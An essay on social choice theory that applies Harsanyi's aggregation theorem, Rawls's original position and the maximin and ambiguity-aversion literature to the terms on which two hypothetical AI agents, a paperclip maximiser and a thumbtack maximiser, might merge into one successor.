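In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen applies the theorem to the design of a friendly AI that must combine the preferences of many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers, and that everybody has the same preference on at least one pair of options.

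The last assumption lets Mennen derive the condition Harsanyi used, that the AI is indifferent whenever everyone else is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers a 99.9% chance of A with a 0.1% chance of C to a 99.9% chance of B with a 0.1% chance of D, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance of C or D is, so the AI can't strictly prefer B to A. By the same argument with A and B swapped, it can't strictly prefer A to B.

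P and T have the required pair of options, since both prefer getting 9/17 each to halving each region. Two agents with exactly opposed interests would have no such pair, but they would also have no reason to merge.

Mennen concludes that an AI that maximises anything other than a weighted sum may make a choice that is bad for everyone. Mennen argues mainly against adding a separate term for equality, on the grounds that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already reflect. In the coin toss example, a successor that averages the two utilities and subtracts a fifth of the gap between them gives each result of the toss a score of 0.3. It therefore chooses the compromise, which scores 0.4, even though both agents prefer the toss.

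Some commenters were unconvinced. One said that a possible bad choice is not decisive until we know how likely and how bad it is. Someone replied that a special rule to do whatever is best for everybody would surely improve an AI that might override everybody, but would stop it from obeying the axioms. For example, if the successor that scores outcomes by the lower utility had this rule, it would toss the coin because both agents want it to, and then prefer the compromise to whichever outcome the toss selected.

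Another commenter noticed an unstated premise, that the people and their preferences are fixed. Otherwise anyone could shift the sum in their favour by creating, destroying or modifying others. Mennen agreed and added the premise to the post.

The discussion also covered the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so would receive nearly all of them. The proposed answer was to multiply its utility by a small number. The freedom in the weights can therefore be useful, since the theorem allows this, but the theorem doesn't determine how small the number should be.

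Another proposal was that the AI should leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would have been without it. This raises the problem of Dai's paperclip and staple makers again, along with the remedy of tossing a coin before building the AI. One objector agreed that the coin toss works but found it unsatisfying, because the parties choose the lottery themselves and the AI they build doesn't embody their joint preferences.

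### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond had already questioned the axioms on similar grounds in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's article. He considers a choice between two people with conflicting interests. Say a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. A group that weights the patients equally is indifferent between giving it to one or the other, so by the independence axiom a fair coin toss is no better than either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance. He was willing to accept independence for an individual's choices but not for a group's, since a group may also care about how it reaches a result.

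A group that maximises a sum can toss a coin between tied options without violating any axiom. But a small change in the scores breaks the tie, as in the two-region example. If paperclips everywhere scored 1 and thumbtacks everywhere scored 0.98, a successor with equal weights would give everything to P, although a toss would lower the expected sum by only 0.01 and give T an even chance.

A better reply is that Diamond's group has the same problem as the successor that kept tossing. Once the coin has landed, handing over the kidney again means giving it to one patient for certain, so another toss again looks fairer. Diamond's defenders can answer that the losing patient has already had a fair chance. That stops the tossing, but it requires the group to remember how it made its choice and let that affect what it does next.

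We can also keep the independence axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that losing a fair toss and losing by decree count as different outcomes. This works well if the losing patient minds being treated unfairly, because the patient's own utilities then reflect the difference. P and T don't mind, since they care only about paperclips and thumbtacks. A successor that valued fair tosses would be adding a concern of its own, which could lead it to go against both agents' preferences. For example, if it gave 0.05 extra to any toss, it would choose a toss worth 0.48 to each agent over a certain 0.5 each.

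For this reason, Diamond's objection seems weaker for P and T than for the two patients. T's strong reason to want the toss is that 0.5 is better than nothing, and T can argue this while the parties are still negotiating the weights.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, while von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers describe choices between gambles, and the two may differ. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, so that everyone is cautious about gambling with it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare giving two people 5 units of welfare each with giving one of them 10 and the other none. The total welfare is the same, but the sum of the square roots is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A group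 that added up these utilities would give priority to the worse off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close the gap. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By the aggregation theorem, the ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

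If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, a utilitarian's ranking can't also be a weighted sum of utilities. The utilitarian is indifferent between welfare levels of (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the two weights must be equal. But the utilitarian is also indifferent between (10, 0) and (5, 5), and with equal weights the sum of square roots is higher for (5, 5). Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, given enough variety in people's preferences, the same conflict rules out every nonlinear relation between utility and welfare, so the two can differ only in their zero point and unit. Any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, therefore maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

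The argument depends heavily on the assumption about gambles. If Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare, she prefers a certain 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utilitarian who ranks gambles by expected total welfare would choose the gamble for her, since its average is 5.5, and would violate ex-ante Pareto. So the assumption excludes people who are cautious about their own welfare, and such people may exist. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, and that they know of no other utilitarian who would. They consider objections to the theorem's conditions, such as Diamond's, a more serious challenge.

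They also admit that the weights may be unequal, which they call a weakness from the utilitarian point of view. P and T can leave aside whether their utilities measure welfare, because each wants to maximize its own expected utility and will judge the merger by that. Whether the utilities measure welfare matters more to an outsider who wants to defend the merger as good for the two agents and not merely acceptable to them.

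## Rawls's original position and the worst-off agent

Harsanyi's observer accepts a deal that leaves T with a fifth of its maximum, and the aggregation theorem permits weights that leave T with nothing. Rawls thought that people who saw one another as equals would reject principles with such results. Rawls (1971) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that someone who wants to protect their own interests has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because others will gain more. He instead gives priority to the people who end up worst off, and defends this by asking what people would agree to in a choice situation he calls the original position.

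### The parties and the veil

The original position is a thought experiment in which representatives of free and equal citizens must agree, unanimously and permanently, on principles for the basic structure of their society, meaning its constitution, economic system, property law and the family. They choose from a list of rival theories, including several forms of utilitarianism, by comparing them two at a time. Rawls wanted the situation to be fair to everyone in it so that whatever the parties agree to will also be fair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls's defenders reply that it creates no new obligations and only helps us work out what follows from convictions about fairness that we already hold.

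According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, each party tries to do as well as possible for the person it represents, as a trustee would. The parties take no interest in one another's aims and feel no envy, so they don't care how their share compares with anyone else's. P and T fit this description well. P, for example, wants paperclips and cares about T's success only because thumbtacks use up material.

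Rawls's thick veil hides each party's aims in life, class, wealth, race, gender, abilities and temperament, as well as their society's history and how rich it is. The parties still know the general findings of economics, psychology and biology. They also know that resources are moderately scarce, that people's aims conflict, and that nobody is strong enough to dominate everybody else.

Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's desires but not which person it is. Rawls thought this was too much to know, because existing institutions have shaped those desires. If a segregated society has taught many of its members to be racist, an observer who weights everyone's preferences equally will count the racist ones too.

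A Rawlsian party representing P would not know that paperclips were at stake, so it couldn't use the figures for the two regions. Rawls deals with this by lifting the veil in stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* describes. The parties first choose principles, then design a constitution knowing their society's resources and political culture. Next, legislators who know the relevant local facts, which here would include the yields of the two regions, apply the difference principle. Judges and officials then apply the laws to particular cases.

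### Primary goods and the two principles

Parties who don't know what they want can't maximise their own utility, but they can try to secure things that are useful for almost any aim, which Rawls calls primary goods. These are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls first described them as things that rational people want whatever else they want. In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, he calls that account ambiguous and says that primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens, who can each form a view of the good life and act on a sense of justice. He holds that we should compare how well off people are by their shares of these goods, not by how far they have satisfied their desires.

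Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last requirement is the difference principle. By the least advantaged, Rawls means the class of working people with the lowest expectations, such as unskilled workers, not the unluckiest individual.

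Rawls ranks the principles in a strict order of priority, with the basic liberties first, followed by fair opportunity, the difference principle, and then efficiency and the sum of advantages. No increase in income, however large, therefore justifies taking away anyone's vote.

Suppose a society has secured liberty and opportunity and can choose between three economic systems. The first gives unskilled workers and managers 10 units of lifetime income each, the second gives workers 14 and managers 25, and the third gives workers 12 and managers 60. The difference principle selects the second system because workers get the most there, even though the first is equal and the third has a higher total, 72 instead of 39.

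The liberties have no obvious counterpart in a merger, because an agent that hands its resources to a successor and ceases to exist has no freedom of conscience left to protect. Rawls also stated a simpler "general conception" for societies that can't yet sustain the priority of liberty. Under it, all primary goods should be shared equally unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favoured. This is probably the part of his theory closest to the situation of P and T.

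### When to prepare for the worst

Under the maximin rule, someone choosing under uncertainty picks the option whose worst result is best. Rawls illustrates it with three decisions whose payoffs, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances the chooser can't control.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
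| Decision C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects C, whose worst result is a gain of $500. It would still select C if circumstance 3 had an 80% chance and the others 10% each, even though the average gain would then be $1,110 for B and $750 for C.

Rawls knew that the rule often gives bad advice. He considers a choice between an option that pays either 0 or *n* and an option that pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin prefers the option that can never pay more than 1, for the sake of a guaranteed thousandth. He thought that the rule made sense only when three conditions hold, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

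- the chooser has no probabilities worth relying on;
- the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

He argued that the original position meets all of these conditions to a high degree. Behind the veil, the parties have no basis for estimating what their society is like or what place they will have in it, and they must be able to justify their choice to their descendants. His two principles guarantee everyone equal liberties and a decent share of resources, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. The principle of utility might, in some conditions, justify seriously restricting some people's liberty for the sake of greater total utility.

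The parties also choose only once, can't renegotiate, and settle the background for every later choice they will make. Rawls denies that they are timid by temperament, since the veil hides their attitudes to risk. Even someone who loves risk would do well to choose cautiously, because they might otherwise spend their life in a repressive society that forbids the risks they enjoy. Harsanyi nevertheless thought that the parties should maximise expected utility.

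Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues that Rawls uses a complex solution for problems he has already assumed away. The objection has some merit. If the guaranteed minimum is worth 0.95 to me, the best possible result 1 and the intolerable one 0, then maximizing expected utility also means taking the guarantee, unless the chance of the best result is above 95%. Rawls came close to accepting this point when he later said that the condition about probabilities plays a minor role and that the other two are crucial.

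The same arithmetic applies to a merger. Suppose that P and T each value half of the universe at 0.95 and all of it at 1. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will then split the universe equally for any weight on P between 0.05 and 0.95. If the agents' utilities have the shape that Rawls's conditions describe, almost any weighted sum protects the worse-off agent, so maximin is unnecessary.

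The utilities in the two-region example do not fit Rawls's conditions. By definition, P values a utility of 9/17 exactly as much as a 9/17 chance (about 53%) of paperclips everywhere, so it has a great deal to gain above that minimum. T has no level below which results become intolerable, since each thumbtack is worth as much to it as the last. Rawls's conditions fit human beings, who have basic needs and convictions that they would never trade, much better than they fit agents that want as many paperclips or thumbtacks as possible.

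### Keeping the agreement

Rawls's other arguments against utilitarianism concern what happens after the veil lifts. Everyone will have to live by the chosen principles for good, and the parties must agree in good faith, so they have to ask whether they could willingly keep the agreement if they turned out to do badly under it. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. Under his principles, the worst-off keep their liberties and know that no other system would have done more for people in their position. The principle of utility may require them to accept poorer lives so that people who are already better off can have more, and Rawls thought few people could do so without resentment.

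The parties must also assume that everyone will know the principles and use them to judge their institutions. Rawls thought this publicity condition counted against utilitarianism, because the losers would know that society had sacrificed their interests on purpose. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that his theory might work better if only an enlightened few knew about it. Others reply that people could learn to accept sacrifices for the general welfare, just as believers have long accepted limits on their self-interest for their religion.

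Rawls answers that people tend to become attached to institutions that look after their interests and to resent those that take advantage of them. A society run on his principles should therefore produce citizens who want to uphold it, and he calls a conception of justice stable when it has this effect. The religious example shows that people can be loyal to demanding principles, but it is inconclusive because believers usually think their religion is good for them too.

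These arguments apply only partly to a merger. P and T need a kind of publicity, because each has to check what the successor will maximise before handing anything over. But once the successor exists, and as long as it keeps the objective they gave it, no separate T remains to feel resentment. The strain comes earlier, while T can still withhold its resources, and its size depends on what T could get by refusing. Resentment would matter more if the agents worked for human owners, who would have to live with the successor's choices for years.

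### Three uses of "maximin"

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty and the difference principle, a standard for judging distributions, are "two very different things". He therefore rejects the reading of the difference principle as the maximin rule applied to incomes, and sets out to defend the principle without using the rule.

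He had good reason to do so, because the rule doesn't lead to the difference principle. In the example of the three economic systems, the parties could compare the difference principle with what Rawls calls restricted utility, which guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a minimum income (here 11), and then maximises average utility. If utility rises in step with income and there are as many managers as workers, restricted utility selects the system with 12 for workers and 60 for managers. Workers there are slightly worse off than they could be, but they keep their liberties and have enough to live on. Neither principle leads to an intolerable result, so one of the conditions for using maximin isn't met.

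Rawls's main argument here appeals to reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference principle starts from equality and allows the better-off to gain as long as the least advantaged gain too. Moving from 10 each to 14 for workers and 25 for managers meets this test. Moving from there to 12 and 60 fails it, because the managers gain 35 but the workers lose 2. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that in his later book *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls measures these gains from an equal division of income and wealth. If he measured them from an existing unjust society, the extra bargaining power that past injustices gave some people would affect the result.

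The parties are not supposed to choose out of a sense of fairness, so they need some other reason to care about reciprocity. Rawls thought that restricted utility would produce a discouraged underclass that depends on welfare and takes no part in politics, and that the parties would want to protect themselves from losing their self-respect in this way. This is an empirical conjecture, and a generous minimum might prevent the harm. In the 1990 preface, he conceded that the case for the difference principle is "less evident" than the case for the liberties and fair opportunity.

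Many economists use a third version, maximin, which ranks outcomes by the lowest utility anyone gets. Shenoy and Martin set out the fuller lexical form, which first maximises the welfare of the worst-off, then that of the second worst-off, and so on. For two agents, the lexical form ranks (0.5, 0.7) above (0.5, 0.5), whereas plain maximin ranks them equally.

| | What it ranks | What it looks at |
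| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin rule | options for one person who faces uncertainty | the worst result that person might get |
| Difference principle | economic systems | the least advantaged group's share of primary goods |
| Maximin over utilities | outcomes for several agents | the lowest utility that any agent gets |

Maximin over utilities is the only one of these we can apply directly to two utility functions. It differs from Rawls's principle because he compares people by their primary goods, to avoid comparing how satisfied they are.

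### What P and T would get

The two-region example closely parallels the reciprocity argument. Suppose P and T start with half of each region, giving each a utility of 0.5. P gives T its half of region 2, which lowers P's utility by 0.05 and raises T's by 0.1. In return, T gives P 3/34 of region 1, about 9%, which lowers T's utility by about 0.07 and raises P's by about 0.08. Both agents now have a utility of 9/17. Measured in utility, this is the kind of improvement on equality that the difference principle allows.

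If T kept giving up region 1, P would gain 0.9 for every 0.8 that T lost. A successor with equal weights would continue until P had the whole region, at (0.9, 0.2), because the sum of utilities keeps rising. This would violate reciprocity, since P's gains would come from T's losses. Maximin over utilities also selects 9/17 each, because every other attainable outcome leaves at least one agent with less.

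Applying the maximin rule behind the veil may not produce this outcome, because the result depends on the available options. If the parties can choose only a fixed merger weight, with no rule for breaking ties, the most any weight guarantees the worse-off agent is 0.2. The maximin rule then leads to (0.9, 0.2), the deal Harsanyi's observer chose. The lottery over weights doesn't help, because one possible draw leaves P with nothing and only the worst final result matters under the maximin rule.

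To get 9/17 each for certain, the parties could build a successor with a weight of 8/17 on P and a rule for breaking the tie, or one that maximises the lower of the two utilities. The second design still works after small errors that would defeat a tie-breaking rule. If region 1 turned out to be worth 0.89 to P instead of 0.9, this successor would adjust the division and give each agent about 0.527. But because it considers only the lower utility, it can reject a gamble that both agents want, such as the project with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.3.

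Maximising the lower utility also requires the agents to agree on more than maximising a weighted sum does. Adding 0.3 to all of T's utilities doesn't change which option maximises a weighted sum. But a successor that maximises the lower utility would now treat T as better off than before. On the original scale, it would give P about 0.69 and T about 0.39. P and T would therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit.

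### Matter, energy and computation

The difference principle avoids this problem by comparing resources, so a version for AI agents needs a substitute for primary goods. The obvious candidates are matter, energy and computation, which correspond roughly to income and wealth. Paperclips and thumbtacks both take matter and energy to make, and an agent with almost any aim needs computation to plan. P and T can measure these resources without comparing how satisfied they are, and an agent that is hard to please gets no extra share.

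Different measures of resources give very different answers. Suppose the two regions contain the same amount of matter. Giving region 1 to P and region 2 to T then divides the matter equally, and it is the only equal division on the Pareto frontier. But its utilities are (0.9, 0.2), the same as the equal-weights successor produces. Measuring resources by mass ignores the fact that region 1 is much more useful to both agents.

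Measuring wealth at market prices accounts for the difference in usefulness. Suppose each agent again starts with half of each region, and they trade at a single price. The market clears when region 1 is four times as expensive as region 2, because T is then willing to hold either. P sells its half of region 2 and uses the proceeds to buy an eighth of region 1. P gains, and T is no better or worse off.

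| What the agents have equal amounts of | P's utility | T's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| utility | about 0.53 | about 0.53 |
| matter, on the Pareto frontier | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| wealth at market prices | about 0.56 | 0.5 |

Rawls would probably object to the exercise, because he says the difference principle isn't meant for dividing a stock of something among given individuals. It is for comparing whole economic systems, in which higher pay for some people may cover their training or help to organise production, and so leave more for everybody. P and T's two regions have fixed yields, and the successor needs no pay. Since inequality wouldn't produce more to share, the difference principle requires equal shares of whatever the parties decide to measure. Unequal shares could be justified if the stock could grow, for example if giving P's factories more energy now would leave both agents with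 more later.

The substitution also leaves out liberties, opportunities and self-respect, even though Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important primary good. Physics makes matter and energy useful to any agent, but Rawls came to define primary goods by the needs of citizens with a sense of justice, and it is doubtful whether P and T are persons of that kind.

Finally, primary goods are things that people hold and use for their own purposes. After the merger, the successor holds everything, so P's share can only mean the resources that the successor must devote to paperclips. The parties could write such a quota into the successor's design, and it would protect each agent even if the yields differed from what they expected. However, a quota of half of each region returns them to (0.5, 0.5) and gives up the gains from specialising that made the merger attractive. A quota of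 half of all the matter allows the successor to specialise, but also allows the outcome where T gets 0.2.

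## Should the parties assign probabilities to who they are?

Harsanyi gives his observer an even chance of being P or T, while Rawls doesn't let the parties use such odds. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, think the two reach different conclusions because they treat uncertainty differently. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks the underlying disagreement is moral. On his account, the equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls leaves chances out to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. P and T hold none of these ideals, so they would need a decision-theoretic reason to accept either method.

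### The job in Chicago

In his 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst possible result of choosing New York is a dull job, and the worst possible result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Under the maximin rule, this person should therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much they want to go. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or get married.

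Harsanyi thinks the basic fault of the maximin rule is a lack of continuity. A remote possibility can determine the choice, and making that possibility a thousand times less likely doesn't change the result. P and T could face the same problem. Suppose a treaty that halves each region is perfectly safe, while a merger would give each agent 9/17 but carries a one-in-a-billion chance that the successor malfunctions and makes nothing. The maximin rule would reject the merger, however large the gain.

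Harsanyi grants that the rule sometimes gives good advice, but claims it does so only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. He says maximin and its relatives were the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed paradoxes like this one.

Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle directly. Besides the doctor with one dose of antibiotic, he describes a society with spare resources that it can't divide between two uses. It can teach higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or give a severely disabled person training that brings a small improvement, such as being able to tie shoelaces. As Harsanyi reads it, the difference principle requires the training, even if a great many people would have to go without higher education as a result.

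Rawls defended such priority by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answers that we don't use someone as a means when we deny them a resource to which they had no prior claim. If we did, refusing one person a great benefit to give another a trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong. This answer is weaker for a merger, because P and T have prior claims. Suppose each starts with half of every region, a share worth 0.5 to it. A successor that leaves T with 0.2 is then using T's former property to make paperclips.

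### Is a merger a basic institution?

In a 1974 passage that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls replied that his criterion was "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a country must also decide whether to direct its medical staff to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked how many people a case must involve to count as large, if morality has different principles for large and small cases.

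Harsanyi seems right that the number of people affected can't matter by itself. But a society's basic structure differs from a doctor's decision in other ways. People live under it for their whole lives, it shapes all their later choices, and they can't easily leave it or make up for its effects elsewhere. A merger of two AI agents has all these features even though it involves only two parties, because it happens once, can't be undone, and governs everything the agents own.

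The merger happens only once, but this helps Rawls less than one might expect. T's utilities already include its attitude to a single, irreversible gamble, so T has no further reason to be cautious just because the choice will never come up again. Human beings might have such a reason, because some results would be intolerable to them.

Rawls has a better answer to the Chicago example: the maximin rule is only for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, and we have good statistics for plane crashes. P and T might likewise have good estimates of how often a successor malfunctions. They could weigh that risk by its probability while staying cautious about which agent they will turn out to be. The remaining dispute is whether not knowing which agent one will be can be treated as a 50% chance of being either.

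### From ignorance to one half

The usual argument that the chooser can assign probabilities to who it is relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which Harsanyi calls the principle of indifference. Suppose nothing the chooser knows distinguishes its being P from its being T. Then any reason to think it is P is equally a reason to think it is T, so the two probabilities must be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is one half. As Harsanyi notes, Rawls agreed that if the parties use probabilities in complete ignorance, equal ones are reasonable, but he objected to using any that didn't rest on empirical evidence.

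Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. It would be foolish to refuse both. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and if you take the second, as if it is at most one half. In the same way, a chooser who must pick between paperclips everywhere and thumbtacks everywhere shows which agent it thinks it is more likely to be, assuming the agents have equal spans.

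He adds that a chooser who uses the maximin rule is acting as if it were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off, and that nothing could justify such a belief. This description isn't quite right, because the belief would have to change with the option. The chooser would have to be sure that it is T when considering (0.9, 0.2) and sure that it is P when considering thumbtacks everywhere. A defender of maximin can reply that the rule doesn't express a belief.

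Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an example that poses a problem for the argument from bets. You know that one coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Many people would say each coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, yet would pay more for a bet on the first. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion, and experimenters have found it in students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

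Such a person will usually prefer a bet on the fair coin to a bet on either side of the strange coin. By Harsanyi's method, this means that heads and tails on the strange coin each have a probability below one half. But the two probabilities must add up to one, so no assignment of probabilities fits these choices. Harsanyi could say that the choices are irrational, since they break the postulates behind his theory. Stefánsson cites some decision theorists who think ambiguity aversion is always or generally a mistake, others who think it is sometimes the more rational attitude, and Marc Fleurbaey, who thinks it may be acceptable in personal choices but not in social ones.

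The chooser behind the veil is closer to the person with the strange coin, because it is already either P or T and doesn't know which. No future toss will decide which one it is.

The principle of insufficient reason also requires a list of possibilities to divide the chances among, and there may be more than one natural list. Suppose P is an alliance of three AIs that all want paperclips. The chooser's chance of wanting paperclips is one half if it counts objectives but three quarters if it counts AIs, in which case the successor will make paperclips in both regions. Harsanyi's second justification for equal chances, that they express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight, doesn't settle which count to use either.

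To assign an equal chance of being each person in a society, the chooser would need to know what positions exist and how many people occupy each. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the ideals behind the original position are incompatible with giving the parties this information. The objection has less force for P and T, who need to know little more than that there are two of them.

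Rawls also thought that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that everybody except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted to give that person too much. In the two-region example, a chooser who takes the equal outcome and turns out to be P gets about 0.37 less than under the unequal deal. One who takes the unequal deal and turns out to be T gets about 0.33 less than under the equal outcome. P therefore has the larger complaint, though someone who gives priority to the worse-off would not count the two equally.

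### A range of probabilities

Harsanyi thought that the only alternative to assigning probabilities was maximin or one of its relatives. Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, develop a theory that includes both his answer and Rawls's. Their observer considers every possible probability of being each individual, so the chance of being P might be anything from 0 to 1. They assume that if the observer prefers one option to another under every one of these probabilities, it prefers that option overall. They also assume that it never minds hedging between two equally good options, and that individuals' names make no difference. With some further axioms, they prove that the observer gives each option the value

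θ × (the lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (the average utility),

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the observer dislikes not knowing the odds. If θ is 0, the observer agrees with Harsanyi, and if θ is 1, it maximises the lowest utility. Each individual's utilities run from 0 to 1, as in the two-region example, because Gajdos and Kandil assume that everyone's utilities have the same range from the observer's point of view.

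| Outcome (P, T) | θ = 0 | θ = 1/17 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.55 | about 0.53 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| (9/17, 9/17) | about 0.53 | about 0.53 | about 0.53 | about 0.53 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | about 0.47 | 0.25 | 0 |

The unequal deal is worth 0.55 − 0.35θ and the equal outcome is worth 9/17 whatever θ is, so the observer prefers the equal outcome when θ is above 1/17. With two agents, θ = 1/17 means giving the better of the two positions a weight of 8/17 instead of 1/2. Equivalently, the observer could believe that the chance of being P is between 8/17 and 9/17 (47% and 53%) and judge each option by the least favourable chance in that range. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen studies the general form of this way of judging options, which allows other ranges of weights.

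Such slight caution is enough because the equal outcome lowers the observer's average by only about 0.02. Other cases require more caution. Suppose region 1 were worth 0.9 to P but only 0.4 to T, and region 2 were worth 0.1 to P and 0.6 to T. Giving each agent its better region now yields 0.9 for P and 0.6 for T, while the best equal outcome is about 0.69 each. The observer prefers equality only if θ is above 5/13, or about 0.38. Whether the parties assign probabilities matters more when the two agents gain more from specialising.

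Gajdos and Kandil think both extremes are unreasonable. An observer with θ = 1 would be as happy to be the worst-off person for certain as to have no idea who they will be, which is hard to believe of anybody. They argue against θ = 0 with an urn that holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. They say most people are indifferent between a bet that pays €100 on black and one that pays €100 on white, but prefer a sure €50 to either. People who dislike risking money would also take the €50, which weakens the example.

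A cleaner test would let the person toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The toss gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn, and someone who values this hedge shows only a dislike of unknown odds. The lottery over merger weights is the same kind of hedge. It gives the chooser an expected 9/17 whether the chooser is P or T, so the ignorant observer values it exactly as much as a guaranteed equal outcome.

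But the agents shouldn't build a successor that reasons like this observer, because with θ above 0 it would keep tossing coins, like the successor that never made a paperclip. They would need to use the observer's rule once to choose the terms, and then bind themselves to those terms.

Rawls also argued that since the agreement must be unanimous, every party has a veto, and the less favoured will accept only inequalities that benefit them. Gajdos and Kandil reply that this could at most show what people would agree to in a negotiation behind the veil, not what a single impartial observer should choose.

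### Caution about known odds

A chooser can accept the 50% chance and still be cautious, as the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, using her own theory of rational choice. The expected utility of a gamble is its worst result plus each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it, so an even chance of 0.9 or 0.2 is worth 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55. Buchak allows people to shrink the chances before multiplying. If they square them, ½ becomes ¼ and the gamble is worth 0.2 + ¼ × 0.7 = 0.375.

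Behind the veil, this leads to a rule that gives more weight to the worse-off without ignoring the better-off. In the two-region example, the chooser picks the equal outcome if they give the half-chance of the better position a weight below 8/17, the same threshold as before. Squaring the probability gives a weight of 1/4, well below that threshold.

Buchak bases her case for caution on a principle about choosing for others. If a stranger needs one of two medical treatments and you don't know how they feel about risk, it seems wrong to pick the riskier one when the two are otherwise about equally good. She concludes that the parties should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. But according to Stefánsson, she also thinks that when we know someone's attitude to risk, we should defer to it. P and T both maximise expected utility. If the veil hides only which of them the chooser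 is, the chooser knows that neither wants extra caution, and Buchak's principle seems to lead back to Harsanyi's answer. Her own veil hides people's attitudes to risk, so it would also have to hide that P and T maximise expected utility.

Nebel (2020) objects in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that weighting of this kind can override what everybody wants. In his first example, which resembles the coin toss between paperclips and thumbtacks, Ann and Bob can have a welfare of 3 each, or an even chance of (8, 0) or (0, 8). Both prefer the gamble if they maximise expected utility. But if the rule squares the chances, either result of the gamble scores 2, so the rule selects 3 each.

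Buchak can reply that Ann and Bob should be cautious too. If they also square the chances, the gamble is worth 2 to each of them, and they agree with the rule. Nebel therefore gives a second example, in which everybody is equally cautious and each state has a 50% chance.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect C | 32 for Cat, 32 for Dan | 56 for Cat, 24 for Dan |
| Prospect D | 32 for Cat, 28 for Dan | 60 for Cat, 32 for Dan |

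Cat gets 32 or 56 from C, and 32 or 60 from D. Dan gets 24 or 32 from C, and 28 or 32 from D. Both should therefore prefer D, however cautious they are. Suppose society first scores each state by the weighted rule and then applies the same caution to the two scores. C scores 32 in both states, while D scores 29 in one and 39 in the other, which comes to 31.5 after adjusting for caution. Society therefore chooses C to avoid a risk that neither Cat nor Dan faces.

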